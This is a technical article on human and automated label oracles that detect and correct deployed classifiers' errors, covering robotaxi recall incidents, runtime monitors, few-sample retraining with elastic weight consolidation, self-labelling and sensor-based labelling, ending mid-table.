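# Human and automated oracles that supply correct labels for a deployed system's misclassifications

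## What a label oracle is and where it sits in a deployed system

A classifier is a program that sorts its inputs into classes, such as emails into spam and not spam, or camera images of a road into open and closed. Driverless cars, industrial robots and security software act on the output of classifiers, and some of that output is wrong. A label oracle is any source, human or automatic, that supplies the correct output for an input. Engineers need one to detect the classifier's errors and to train it not to repeat them. The word "oracle" comes from software testing, where William Howden introduced it in 1978, according to *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* by Barr, Harman and colleagues.

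In April and May 2026, driverless taxis from Alphabet's Waymo drove into freeway construction zones in Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo reported the events to the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists six events in Phoenix, in which cars drove past ramp closure signs without recognising them. In the Bay Area, seven cars passed between the cones that closed off a lane, all on 18 May. Rerunning the same software on the same images would most likely have given the same wrong answer, so the correction had to come from another source, in this case people. An internal safety committee at Waymo reviewed the events, and a rider posted footage of one trip on X, as The Next Web's *Waymo issues its sixth recall after robotaxis drove into highway construction zones* reports.

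The correct answer for an input is its ground truth, and a misclassification is an output that differs from it. For the Phoenix cars, the ground truth was that the ramp was closed. It is less clear whether the Bay Area events were misclassifications. Waymo attributed them to software that gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or" failed to recognise the construction zone, and only the second is a misclassification. If a car recognised the zone and drove in anyway, a corrected label would not have fixed the problem.

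Field errors often follow from distribution shift, a difference between the inputs a classifier receives in deployment and those in its training data. In *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*, a review of 136 studies, Naveed, Barnett and colleagues (2025) distinguish data drift, in which the inputs themselves change, from concept drift, in which the relation between input and right answer changes. A new layout of traffic cones would be data drift, while fraudsters adopting a wording that used to be harmless would be concept drift. Concept drift is harder for people who collect labels, because labels that used to be correct become wrong.

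### The oracle problem

To test a program, someone runs it on an input and compares the output with the correct one. Fontes and Gay (2021), in *Using Machine Learning to Generate Test Oracles*, give the example of a routine that converts text to capitals. The test passes it a string, and the oracle is the line that compares the result with the same string in capitals. That line is easy to write because everyone agrees on what capitals are. Many programs have no full specification, so a tester has to check their outputs by hand. Barr and colleagues call the difficulty of telling correct behaviour from incorrect the test oracle problem. They note that nearly four decades of research on generating test inputs automatically did not solve it.

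Formally, they treat a test oracle as a partial function D. It takes a record of a test (what the tester did and how the system responded) and returns true or false, but has no value for some records. Ground truth is an ideal oracle G, which has a value for every record and is always right. D is sound if D(a) implies G(a), so that it never accepts a wrong output. It is complete if G(a) implies D(a), so that it never rejects a correct one. Real oracles cannot, in general, be both. *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing* calls these two errors a miss and a false alarm, and defines an oracle only as a tool that helps a tester decide.

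Asking an oracle the same question several times sometimes helps. Barr and colleagues also define a probabilistic oracle, and point out that if its chance of being right about an input exceeds one half by a fixed margin, asking enough times gives any desired level of confidence about that input. This requires the oracle's mistakes to vary from one time to the next, but a second image model that mistakes a snow-covered sign for a blank board will probably do so every time.

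With learned classifiers the problem is worse, because engineers tend to use machine learning where they cannot write the rule down. No document states which arrangements of pixels amount to a closed ramp. During development, a dataset of images labelled by people stands in for the missing specification, and the classifier is right if it matches their labels. Liem and Panichella (2020), in *Oracle Issues in Machine Learning and Where to Find Them*, observe that one could argue there is no oracle problem at that stage. The problem returns once the classifier receives inputs that nobody has labelled. Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo (2023), in *Iterative Assessment and Improvement of DNN Operational Accuracy*, quote Murphy and colleagues as saying that for arbitrary input there is "no reliable test oracle to indicate what the correct output should be".

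Some systems are exceptions because their whole environment is a formal model. *Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers Using Model Checking* (2026) tests language models on questions about a Markov decision process, a mathematical description of states, actions and the probability that each action leads from one state to another. A program called a model checker can compute the exact answer for each state, which nobody can do for a freeway, and that answer is the oracle.

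Even the dataset that serves as the oracle during development contains doubtful labels. Liem and Panichella ran four well-known vision models on the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 categories. For 2,269 of the images (4.5%), none of the models had the official label among its five most likely answers. Liem and Panichella argue that when several good models consistently disagree with a label, the label may be wrong. This is a heuristic, and some of those images are surely just hard. But they also found pairs of categories that overlap in meaning, such as "laptop" and "notebook". ImageNet gives each image only one label, so a labeller could in good faith choose one of these words when the dataset has the other.

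Learning theory uses the word "oracle" in a related sense. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (2026) writes EX(c, D) for a source that gives a learner examples, with each input drawn from the distribution D and labelled correctly for the concept c. A deployed system meets neither condition. Its labels contain errors (label noise), and its labelled inputs are only those that somebody sent for review, so they do not represent everything the classifier sees (selective labelling). The paper's notation also covers faulty oracles whose later examples depend on earlier ones. These seem closer to a deployed system, where each retraining changes which inputs come up for review next.

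### From a noticed error to a new version

Learning from a field error starts when a person or program notices that an output is probably wrong. An oracle then labels the input, and a second person or source checks the label. Engineers retrain the classifier by updating its parameters on the new data, which in some designs takes only a few samples. They test the result on inputs it was not trained on, including ordinary ones that the old version got right, because retraining can introduce errors on those. Then they deploy the new version, and monitoring for errors resumes.

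Guerriero and colleagues describe much the same cycle of monitoring, assessment, labelling, retraining, verification and deployment, but without a separate check on the labels. In their cycle, the newly labelled examples go into both the training data and the data on which engineers verify the retrained classifier. This keeps the test close to current conditions, but if a labeller makes the same mistake in both sets, the classifier will learn the mistake and still pass the test. A careful labeller is not enough of a safeguard, because when the classifier rarely errs, even occasional labelling slips can make up a large share of the corrections.

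### Verdicts, labels and abstentions

Some oracles return only a verdict of right or wrong. The automatic judges that Guerriero and colleagues use, for example, mark each output of the classifier as pass or fail. One of their example rules returns "fail" if a car is already moving at 50 km/h on a street with a 50 km/h limit and the system decides to accelerate. The rule does not use the camera images or the output the network should have produced from them.

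A label is the correct class, and retraining ordinarily needs one. How far a verdict of "right" or "wrong" can replace it depends on the number of classes. If the verdict is "right", the classifier's output is the label. A verdict of "wrong" also identifies the label if there are only two classes, but among ImageNet's 1,000 categories it leaves 999 candidates.

Fontes and Gay found a similar divide among 22 studies that used machine learning to build oracles for ordinary software. In 55% of the studies the oracle produced the expected output, and in 18% it produced only a verdict. In the other 27% it produced relations that must hold between outputs, such as sin(x) = sin(π − x). If a program's outputs break that relation, at least one of them is wrong, but the relation doesn't show which.

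The remaining possibility is that the oracle abstains. Formally, this is an input on which the partial function D has no value. In practice, a reviewer looks at a blurred image and declines to answer. A forced guess would often be worse, but an abstention takes up the reviewer's time and yields no label. People also abstain on the difficult inputs, which may be the ones on which the classifier most needs correction.

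What people can do with an oracle's answer depends on when it arrives. On 20 June 2026, an empty driverless car belonging to Zoox entered a fire scene that was obscured by heavy smoke and not marked off with cones. The car braked hard while trying to steer away, then stopped. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), it then reversed with guidance from a remote operator. On 15 July, 25 days later, Zoox released software that was better at detecting heavy smoke.

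The operator's help was useful only because it came while the car was stopped. It did not require a label, because backing out was the right move whether the network had missed smoke, steam or fog. A delay of some weeks does little harm to later training, but training does require a label. "Reverse" is not a class, so someone has to go back to the recording and mark what was in it before a classifier can learn from the event.

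### Runtime monitors

A runtime monitor is a component that watches a classifier at work and flags outputs or inputs likely to involve an error. It can seldom compare an output with ground truth, which, as Naveed and colleagues note, is often unavailable at that point, so it relies on indirect signs. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, group monitors by the sign they rely on. They built one of each kind for a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft:

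- The monitor of operating conditions checks whether the system is working where its designers meant it to work. It compares the aircraft's position, roll, pitch and yaw with the limits of a normal landing approach.
- The monitor of unfamiliar inputs compares each image with the training data. It measures brightness, saturation, entropy and the amount of edges, and flags an image with an extreme value on any of them.
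- The monitor of abnormal model behaviour looks at the network's internal values. It holds a record of the values that went with correct detections in training, and flags a detection whose values fall outside that record.

The network made errors on about 20% of 2,212 synthetic test images, counting even a loosely placed box around the runway as an error. With all three monitors running, 9.7% of the images were errors that the monitors flagged, 10.5% were errors that they missed, and 31.1% were correct outputs that they flagged anyway. The monitors therefore caught just under half of the errors, and about three in four flags were false alarms. Dario and colleagues describe the gains from combining monitors as nearly additive, which slightly overstates the gain for the full set. Running alone, the monitors caught errors on 4.6%, 4.1% and 4.0% of the images, which add up to 12.7%, compared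 with the 9.7% they caught together.

The monitors also fail in different ways. On images with heavy added noise, the monitor for unfamiliar inputs flagged every image, including the 18% that the network still classified correctly. The monitor of model behaviour caught few of the errors. The network was wrong on 81.6% of these images, and the flagged errors came to 4.7%.

These figures show why a flag can't serve as a label. A flag on a landing image doesn't show where the runway is, and in this experiment most flagged outputs were already correct. Engineers who treated every flag as proof of an error would mostly train the network away from correct answers. False alarms do harm even when an oracle identifies them. If the system has to act immediately, each one takes the network's output out of use for that image. If the aim is to train later, each one uses up part of the label budget, which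 is the number of labels a team can obtain in a given period or for a given sum. Errors that aren't flagged never reach an oracle.

### Five questions

Five questions help to judge any arrangement of this kind:

1. How does anyone notice the errors?
2. What evidence does the oracle have that the classifier lacked?
3. How often is the oracle wrong?
4. What do its answers cost, in money, time or interrupted service?
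5. What did retraining achieve?

An oracle that uses the same images and learned from the same data as the classifier will tend to fail on the same inputs (correlated error), so its agreement with the classifier is weak evidence that the label is correct.

In Waymo's construction zones, people noticed the errors after the cars had driven in. At least in Phoenix, they also had better evidence than the cars did, because the closures were planned in advance and someone could look them up. Waymo gave NHTSA no error rate for its reviewers. It restricted freeway driving after the events of 18 May and began to resume it on 25 June.

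Waymo installed new software on all its driverless vehicles between 16 and 29 June. The changes improved recognition of freeway construction zones and gave them more priority over other hazards, though Waymo did not tell the regulator whether it had retrained a classifier. According to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, the California Department of Motor Vehicles restricted Waymo's freeway driving on 11 November, calling it "an imminent hazard to public safety". Three Waymo cars had entered an active construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame. The department noted that such incursions had continued despite the corrective steps Waymo took after 18 May, according to Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026).

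## A classifier that adapts in the field: the Bristol and Thales work

Researchers at the University of Bristol and Thales, a defence and electronics company, developed methods for detecting probable errors and for retraining a network on very few examples, two of the steps that a self-correcting classifier needs. The work grew out of Abanoub Ghobrial's doctoral project, which he says in *Delving into AI for autonomous systems* began in March 2020. The university awarded his doctorate in June 2024, according to its *Mr Abanoub Ghobrial* page.

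*Trustworthy Adaptation of DNN Classifiers*, a poster by Ghobrial, Asgari and Eder, covers the whole loop of detecting a deep neural network's (DNN's) errors, finding the correct labels and retraining it. The poster cites papers for detection and retraining, but offers only a "concept for automated label correction". In the retraining paper, *Operational Adaptation of DNN Classifiers using Elastic Weight Consolidation*, Ghobrial, Zheng and colleagues (2022) write that "we assume that the correct labels are available for misclassified observations". This assumption is reasonable for studying retraining on its own, but it means the accuracy figures below describe a system with a perfect oracle.

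### Checking a person by parts

An object detector draws boxes around things in an image and gives each box a class and a confidence score. The simplest monitor discards boxes with low confidence, but that score comes from the same opaque network whose output is in doubt. In *A Trustworthiness Score to Evaluate DNN Predictions*, Ghobrial, Hond and colleagues (2023) therefore propose looking for distinctive parts of the object instead. For a person, they chose a face, a palm and legs.

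The main detector in their experiment was YOLOv5, a widely used network. It first produces its "person" boxes. Three separate detectors then search the same image for faces, palms and legs, and the monitor measures how far each part overlaps each box. The trustworthiness score (TS) of a box is

TS = Σ β · a · R

with one term for every part found in the image. R is the overlap between the part and the box. The switch a is 1 if the overlap reaches a set limit and 0 if it does not, and β is a weight for that type of part. Ghobrial and colleagues set the limit at 70%, after looking at sample images, and every β at 1. Suppose R is the share of the part that lies inside the box. A box containing 90% of a face, 80% of a pair of legs and 40% of a palm then scores 0.9 + 0.8 = 1.7, because the palm falls below the limit. If the total exceeds a threshold, the monitor accepts the detection.

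The researchers compared the score with plain confidence on two image collections, INRIA Person (902 images) and COCO (328,000). Their main measure was precision, the share of accepted boxes that contain a person. The score improved precision by about 20% on average, but the gain fell from about 40% at a low confidence threshold to nothing at high ones. An engineer who keeps only high-confidence boxes would therefore gain little. The score also had its own threshold, which the researchers tuned at each confidence setting using ground truth that a deployed system does not have.

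When the score used only faces, it did worse than confidence on F1, a measure that combines precision with the share of real people found. Adding palms helped slightly, but the score overtook confidence only with the addition of legs.

The part detectors use the same image as the main detector, so their only advantage is that they look for something different in it. The face and palm detectors came from outside projects. For legs, the researchers trained a small version of YOLOv5 on the lower halves of COCO's "person" boxes. The main detector had also learned from COCO, so its errors and the leg detector's seem likely to be correlated. Ghobrial and colleagues acknowledge that the part detectors are themselves neural networks and may fail on unfamiliar inputs.

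The score is more useful for choosing which boxes an oracle should examine than for labelling them. Someone who stands behind a parked car with their back to the camera shows no face, palm or legs, so the score may reject them. If engineers labelled such rejections "not a person" and retrained the detector on them, it would learn to ignore partly hidden pedestrians. A mannequin could pass the check because it has every part.

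### People the detector missed

The trustworthiness score applies only to boxes that exist. A missed person has no accepted box, so Ghobrial and colleagues added a suspiciousness score for the whole image. It is the summed area of all the boxes that fell below the confidence threshold:

SS = Σ R

where R is now the area of one low-confidence box. The idea is that large areas of doubtful detections suggest that something real is among them. As a baseline, the researchers flagged any image with at least one low-confidence box. The suspiciousness score improved precision over this by about 10% at low thresholds and by nothing at high ones, for an average of about 5%.

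If the detector produces no box for a person, not even a low-confidence one, that person adds nothing to the sum. Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026), in *TRIM*, make this point about confidence-based monitors in general, and they monitor the network's internal values instead. Their base detector finds road users in point clouds from a LiDAR, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses. TRIM records the mean, standard deviation, maximum, and 5th and 95th percentiles of each channel in chosen layers of that network. A small second network uses these statistics from four successive frames to estimate the probability that the detector has missed something.

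Yatbaz and colleagues tested TRIM on 6,019 frames from NuScenes, a public set of driving recordings. In 918 of them, the detector had missed at least one road user in a corridor up to 50 metres ahead. They measured AUROC, the probability that a monitor ranks a random frame with a miss above a random frame without one. Guessing scores 0.5. TRIM scored 0.704, and the same monitor restricted to single frames scored 0.686. A baseline built on the detector's highest confidence score did worse than guessing, at 0.436. Yatbaz and colleagues suspect that crowded frames contain both more misses and more high-confidence detections. The suspiciousness score adds up doubtful boxes, so this result is not direct evidence against it.

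TRIM is still far from usable as an alarm. To catch 95% of the frames with a miss, it has to flag 75.9% of the frames without one (81.8% for the single-frame version). On this test set, it would flag about 79% of all frames, and fewer than one flag in five would be correct. At a setting that catches only half of the misses, roughly one flag in four would be correct. A flag also doesn't identify the missed object, so an oracle would have to search the frame. The monitor needs little computation, and its final network takes 0.159 milliseconds per decision on an ordinary processor. Yatbaz and colleagues recommend using it as one signal among others.

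### Rules of the road as oracles

The Bristol group also worked on detecting errors through their consequences. It translated rules from the UK Highway Code into logical expressions that a computer can check as a vehicle drives, and tried them in simulated overtaking. A rule might set the gap a car must leave before it pulls back in. The expressions act as assertions, which are checks in a program that raise an error if a condition doesn't hold. This assertion-based oracle uses the Highway Code as its standard, so nobody has to label an image.

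An oracle that checks for broken rules is further from the classifier than a check on bounding boxes. Its standard does not come from the training data, which is an advantage, but a broken rule shows only that something went wrong. The cause could be a misclassified lorry, a planning fault or weak brakes. Many misclassifications break no rule, for instance if a car mistakes a cyclist for a pedestrian but would give either the same room. The check also needs the other vehicles' positions. A simulator has the true positions, but on a real road they may come from the same perception system that made the mistake.

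### Why a few new examples can ruin a network

Once new examples are labelled, the usual remedy is to add them to the original training data and retrain from scratch. Ghobrial and colleagues note that this can take hours or days, and that taking machines out of service for it becomes uneconomic as the number of machines grows. They wanted a network to adapt during operation, using only the examples it had just encountered.

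Training on those alone tends to cause catastrophic forgetting, a drastic loss of what the network had learned. Each training step changes the network's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to reduce the error on the current examples. With thousands of varied examples, the steps that help one class at the expense of another roughly balance out, but with only two, the weights shift to fit those two. A smaller learning rate, which shortens each step, limits the forgetting but also limits what the network learns.

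Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which Kirkpatrick and colleagues at DeepMind introduced in 2017, holds back the weights that matter most for the old knowledge and lets the others move. It follows from Bayes' rule. Suppose a network with weights w has trained on old data A and now receives new data B. Given both, the probability of the weights is proportional to P(B | w) · P(w | A). Taking the negative logarithm turns this product into a sum of two losses. One of them, −log P(B | w), is the ordinary training loss on the new data. The other, −log P(w | A), captures what the old data implied about the weights, and computing it exactly would require going back to that data. EWC replaces it with a quadratic bowl centred on the old weights, which is a good approximation close to them. The loss becomes

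L(w) = L_new(w) + (λ/2) Σᵢ Fᵢ (wᵢ − wᵢ*)²

- L_new(w) is the classification loss on the new samples. It is the only term that contains their labels.
- wᵢ* is the value of weight i in the original network, and wᵢ is its value now.
- Fᵢ is the Fisher information for weight i. It measures how strongly the network's output probabilities on the old data respond to a small change in that weight, so a high value marks a weight that the old knowledge depends on.
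- λ sets the balance between keeping old knowledge and learning from the new samples.

Ghobrial and colleagues call their method DIRA, for Dynamic Incremental Regularised Adaptation. It minimises this loss by gradient descent, which repeatedly subtracts the gradient times the learning rate η. The derivative of the penalty with respect to wᵢ is λFᵢ(wᵢ − wᵢ*), so the update is

wᵢ ← wᵢ − η [∂L_new/∂wᵢ + λFᵢ(wᵢ − wᵢ*)]

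Their printed version of the rule has a minus sign where this derivation gives a plus. If a weight has moved from 1.0 to 1.2, with F = 10 and λ = 1, the penalty's gradient is 2, and subtracting η times 2 brings the weight back towards 1.0. With the printed sign, the penalty would push it further away. This looks like a misprint, since the loss is standard and *Avoid Catastrophic Forgetting with Rank-1 Fisher from Diffusion Models* (2025) gives the same objective with a plus sign before the penalty.

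It is less clear how much the penalty helps prevent forgetting. DIRA's near-optimal settings were η = 0.00001 and λ = 1, with ten passes through the samples. At these settings, the penalty removes only Fᵢ/100,000 of a weight's displacement at each step. With 100 samples there are at most 1,000 steps, so a weight with Fᵢ = 1 would lose about 1% of its displacement in total. The tiny learning rate probably does the most to prevent forgetting, unless the F values are large, which depends on how the code scales them.

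Later work also questions the F values themselves. van de Ven (2025), in *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning*, finds that the most common way of computing them is cruder than an approximation that optimisation researchers advise against. Liu and Chang (2026), in *Elastic Weight Consolidation Done Right for Continual Learning*, show that EWC sometimes misjudges the importance of weights because gradients vanish. When a network is almost certain of its answers, its gradients are close to zero, so a weight it relies on can appear unimportant.

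### What retraining achieved with correct labels

The group's early experiments used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and a version of it with three kinds of added noise. The network received ten noisy examples one at a time and retrained after each. An automatic search chose λ and η by minimising a retraining score. The score sums the shortfall for every original digit whose accuracy drops below a set floor, then adds the error rate on the new noisy examples. If the floor is 95%, only one digit falls below it, to 93%, and accuracy on the noisy examples is 80%, the score is 2 + 20 = 22.

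With EWC, accuracy on the original digits stayed close to its starting level. Without it, accuracy dropped widely, and the network suffered catastrophic forgetting on some digits. The network without EWC did slightly better on the new noisy digits, which Ghobrial and colleagues attribute to overfitting. Accuracy also fell on some kinds of noisy digit that the network had not yet encountered, which they consider acceptable because those inputs were not part of its working environment. However, a machine that moves around may well encounter such inputs later.

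DIRA's main tests used three sets of photographs: CIFAR-10C, which has ten classes of small images, CIFAR-100C, which has 100, and ImageNet-C, which has ImageNet's 1,000. The photographs had 15 kinds of artificial corruption at the highest severity, including noise, blur, snow, fog and low contrast. For each corruption, the network retrained on 100 correctly labelled samples. Average accuracy rose from 59.6% to 74.5% on CIFAR-10C, from 31.4% to 45.8% on CIFAR-100C and from 13.8% to 24.7% on ImageNet-C. The gains varied by corruption. On CIFAR-10C, accuracy rose from 19.2% to 60.2% for low-contrast images but fell from 79.8% to 79.5% for images with JPEG compression.

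Ghobrial summarises the gains as about 25% on average and about 40% in some conditions. The 25% appears to be a relative increase, since a rise from 59.6% to 74.5% is 14.9 percentage points, or 25% of the starting figure. The 40% appears to be in percentage points, since it matches the low-contrast result only in that measure.

Results with very few samples matter more for a machine that has just made its first mistake. On CIFAR-10C, training at an ordinary learning rate (0.01) without the penalty caused catastrophic forgetting, and more samples did not raise accuracy above the unadapted network's. A much lower rate mostly solved this. With one or two samples, DIRA, which uses the penalty, still forgot less than low-rate training, and it was more accurate with fewer than ten, but the two methods converged as samples accumulated.

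Ghobrial and colleagues also compared DIRA on ImageNet-C with three methods that use no labels from the new conditions. TTT trains on an auxiliary task that needs no labels. NORM and DUA adjust the statistics the network uses to rescale its internal values.

| Method | Labels per corruption | Average accuracy on ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 0 | 13.8% |
| TTT | 0 | 16.4% |
| DUA | 0 | 21.8% |
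| NORM | 0 | 22.7% |
| DIRA | 100 | 24.7% |

DIRA had the best average and did best on eight of the 15 corruptions. It beat NORM by two percentage points, though NORM needs many more images. A hundred samples can cover at most a tenth of ImageNet's classes, so most of DIRA's gain probably comes from adjusting to the general look of the corrupted images. Much of that adjustment can be done without an oracle.

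Methods without labels have also improved since. *Effortless Active Labeling for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) lists one that cuts average error over the same 15 kinds of corruption from 82.0% to 52.0%, while DIRA cut error on ImageNet-C from 86.2% to 75.3%. The unadapted networks differ, so the figures are not directly comparable, but DIRA's claim to state-of-the-art results is out of date. If a network can adjust to fog without labels, labels are better used on the errors that remain. *WISE-ATTA* (2026) addresses the related problem of when to request labels for a deployed model on a limited labeling budget.

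Another reason for caution about EWC is that, according to *Fishers for Free?* (2025), earlier research showed it performs poorly when the classes stay the same but the appearance of the inputs changes, which is DIRA's setting. DIRA may partly avoid this problem because each retraining restarts from the original network, so it does not have to preserve a long series of adaptations in one set of weights.

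### One wrong label out of two

All of these experiments used correct labels. One wrong label would be 1% of the data with 100 samples but half of it with two, where the training loss weights both samples equally.

Suppose an oracle is wrong 5% of the time and its mistakes are independent. A set of two samples then has about a 10% chance of containing at least one wrong label, which would make at least half the set wrong. A set of 100 almost certainly contains some wrong labels, but they will usually make up around 5% of it. Adapting from very few samples is therefore riskier, even though most updates will use only correct labels.

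The assumption that labelling errors are independent is also optimistic. In the MNIST paper, one field error yields an "instance", meaning several observations of the same thing from a short stretch of video. A person or program that mislabels the first frame will probably mislabel the rest. The group also used data augmentation, which makes altered copies of each sample, so every copy of a mislabelled sample carries the same wrong label.

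The EWC penalty cannot detect wrong labels, because it depends only on how far each weight has moved and how important that weight was for the old data. DIRA starts each retraining at the original weights, where the penalty is zero, so the labels alone determine the first step. As the weights move away, the penalty resists the change whether the labels are right or wrong. It can limit the damage a wrong label does to old knowledge, but it will also hinder learning from a correct label that requires a change in important weights.

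The classification loss also cannot distinguish a network's error from an oracle's. Suppose a network is confident that an image shows a dog and the oracle labels it "cat". The loss is just as large, and changes the weights just as much, whether the label corrects the network's mistake or is itself wrong. The retraining score may not reveal a wrong label either, because its labels for the new examples come from the same oracle. Determining which one is wrong requires information from outside the retraining step.

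Restarting from the original network offers some protection against bad labels, because anyone who later finds one can delete the sample and retrain from weights it never affected. A system that updates its latest version each time has no such starting point. Ghobrial and colleagues did not measure how far wrong labels reduce accuracy. The drop may be smaller than the arithmetic suggests, since the learning rate is tiny and much of the gain seems not to depend on labels.

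### A system that labels its own data

Ghobrial and colleagues planned to remove the need for labels by combining DIRA with self-supervised methods. Doak, Smith and Ingram, of Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, had already described a more direct approach, called SUMER, in *Self-Updating Models with Error Remediation*. A deployed model uses its own predictions as labels, and a separate procedure tries to find and correct the wrong ones each time before the model retrains.

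Self-labelling can work when the unlabelled data have a clear structure. One of the Bristol and Thales tests used points that form two interlocking crescents, one for each class. A few labelled points were enough for accuracy to exceed 95%, because labels can spread from each point to its neighbours along the crescent. The initial labelled points had to be well placed, though, as a different choice from the same data lowered accuracy by about 15%.

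The team also tested self-updating on satellite images, some of which contain ships. It improved accuracy by about 10% when only 5–10% of the images had labels at the start, but the benefit disappeared as the share of labelled images grew. The team then gave wrong labels to 20% of the initial training data and used Rank Pruning as the corrector. Rank Pruning estimates how often each class's labels are wrong, removes that share of the least confident examples and reweights the rest. SUMER came closer than the other versions to matching a model trained on correct labels, but it did only slightly better than a model that had its initial labels cleaned once and never updated itself.

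Doak and colleagues attribute this small gain to what they call model coupling, a form of correlated error. A corrector that learned from the same features as the classifier produces the same labels, so it estimates an error rate near zero and corrects nothing. Rank Pruning also assumes that errors are random among the images of a class, but a classifier's errors depend on the image. Random errors are detectable because most similar images have the right label. If a model misses every ship moored beside a pier, the similar images are mislabelled too, and comparing them doesn't reveal the mistake.

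Errors can then propagate from one round to the next. Suppose the model labels a moored ship "no ship" with high confidence. The image joins the training data with that label, and after retraining, the model gives the same answer more confidently and also gives it for ships that look a little different. Those images join the training data in the next round. Confidence is a poor safeguard against this. Doak and colleagues point out that a model can be confident about an input far from its decision boundary because it had no training data in that region, when its confidence there ought to be low.

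SUMER therefore cannot replace the oracle that DIRA assumes. DIRA requires a label that contradicts the classifier, but self-labelling starts with the classifier's own answer, so a confident misclassification becomes the label unless the corrector catches it. The test on noisy ship images also left out 1,000 pictures of partial ships and 1,000 that models commonly misclassify, because the team treated them as concept drift, which it did not address. A deployed system would most need an oracle for cases like these. Doak and colleagues suggest remedies including an independent correction model and a different view of the data, such as one from another sensor.

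## Automated labels from better evidence: other sensors and later frames

A second sensor, one of the remedies Doak and colleagues suggest, gives the oracle evidence that the classifier lacked. A camera records colours, while a laser scanner measures the shape of the ground. Later frames can also provide new evidence. A car's onboard network has to classify a distant pedestrian immediately, but a program that processes the recording overnight can use frames from two seconds later, when the car was closer. Either kind of oracle has to make different mistakes from the original classifier, which is harder to arrange than it looks, but it doesn't have to be a better classifier in general.

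### A laser scanner that labelled camera pixels

An early example is Stanley, a driverless Volkswagen from Stanford University. In October 2005 it won the Grand Challenge, a race over about 212 km of desert tracks run by DARPA, the US defence research agency. Laser scanners on its roof could reliably find obstacles up to about 22 metres ahead. According to *Stanley: The Robot That Won the DARPA Grand Challenge* by Thrun and colleagues (2006), this range was enough for 25 mph, but the team estimated that the car would need to reach 35 mph. A camera could record the track much further ahead, but it was difficult to tell a program what the track looked like because the surface and the light kept changing.

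Dahlkamp and colleagues (2006), in *Self-supervised Monocular Road Detection in Desert Terrain*, used the vehicle's lasers to label the camera's pixels. Their program identified the pixels showing a patch of ground just ahead that the lasers had found free of obstacles, and used them as examples of drivable ground. It summarised their colours as a few Gaussian distributions, each with a typical colour and a spread, and merged these with distributions from earlier frames. It then classified other pixels in the image as drivable if their colours closely matched these distributions, including pixels showing ground far beyond the lasers' range. The process ran continuously during the drive without any human labelling.

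With the camera, Stanley could look for a clear corridor 40 metres ahead, nearly twice the range of the lasers. Dahlkamp and colleagues found from the race logs that the car would have been too slow to win without the camera.

The method assumes that drivable ground far away has the same colours as drivable ground nearby, and the lasers cannot check this. Where the surface changes, the program rejects good ground. In an example from Thrun and colleagues, it rejected the grass beside a paved road while the car was on the pavement, then accepted it once the car had moved onto the grass. The opposite error is more dangerous, because the program could mistake a rock the colour of the track for drivable ground.

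The team limited the harm by letting the camera affect only the car's speed, while steering relied on the lasers. If the camera found no clear corridor out to 40 metres, Stanley slowed to 25 mph. Wrongly rejecting good ground therefore delayed the car slightly. If the camera wrongly accepted a rock, the lasers could still detect it, but the car would be approaching faster than was safe given their range.

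The laser map also contained errors. The mapping program combined successive scans, so a small error in the car's estimated tilt could make flat ground look like an obstacle. A simple version of the program marked 12.6% of drivable ground as obstacles in the team's data. To tune a better version, the team had a person drive the car, then labeled the ground it drove over as drivable and a strip on each side as obstacle. Some of the strip labels were wrong, since the ground beside a track is often flat too, but tuning on them still reduced the false obstacles to 0.002%.

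### Ground that a robot has walked on

Later robots have made more use of this kind of label. *Fast Traversability Estimation for Wild Visual Navigation* (Frey, Mattamala and colleagues, 2023) describes work with ANYmal, a four-legged robot, in forests and grassland. Laser scanners do badly there because tall grass has the shape of a solid obstacle. The robot's own movement is better evidence, because walking through the grass shows that it is passable.

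A person first steers the robot for a few minutes. The system compares the commanded speed with the speed the robot reached and uses the difference to score the ground, with a large shortfall indicating difficult terrain. It then finds the same ground in camera images taken moments earlier and labels those pixels with the score. A small network learns to predict the score from the image alone. In under five minutes of training in the field, the system learned to recognise passable terrain, and the robot later followed a 1.4 km footpath.

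The robot gets these labels only for ground it has walked on, and operators don't steer it into hazards such as ponds to collect counterexamples. Frey and colleagues therefore also train the network to reconstruct the image features of ground the robot has walked on, and treat a poor reconstruction as a sign of unfamiliar terrain. This is a reasonable precaution, but it measures unfamiliarity rather than danger, so a safe surface that the robot has never crossed may score as badly as water.

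### Labelling a drive after it is over

For driverless cars, the extra evidence usually comes from time. Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Offboard 3D Object Detection from Point Cloud Sequences*, describe a system from Waymo that labels LiDAR recordings after the drive. "Offboard" means that the program runs away from the vehicle, so it can take its time and use frames from both before and after the moment in question. Its output is a 3D box around each vehicle and pedestrian in every frame. The recordings last about 20 seconds and contain ten frames per second. The system processes them in five steps:

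1. A detector finds objects in each frame. It merges the current scan with the four before it, processes the result at ten different rotations and combines the answers.
2. A tracker links the boxes that seem to belong to the same object.
3. For each object, the program cuts out the LiDAR points in and around its boxes from every frame in which it appears.
4. A simple classifier decides from the object's path whether it stayed still throughout. For vehicles it is right more than 99% of the time.
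5. If the object is a parked vehicle, the program merges all its points into one cloud and fits a single box. For a moving object, it fits a new box in each frame, using points from five frames and the object's boxes from up to 101.

Processing a 20-second recording takes about 15 minutes on one graphics processor, with most of that time spent on the first step. This is far too slow for a moving car but acceptable for an overnight job.

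Qi and colleagues also tested versions that use less evidence. The table gives the share of vehicle boxes that overlapped the reference box by more than 70%, using an overlap measure explained below.

| Evidence used | Parked vehicles | Moving vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| Detector, one frame | 67.2% | 80.1% |
| Detector, current and four earlier frames | 74.0% | 82.2% |
| Full system, earlier frames only | 77.6% | 84.3% |
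| Full system, earlier and later frames | 82.3% | 85.7% |

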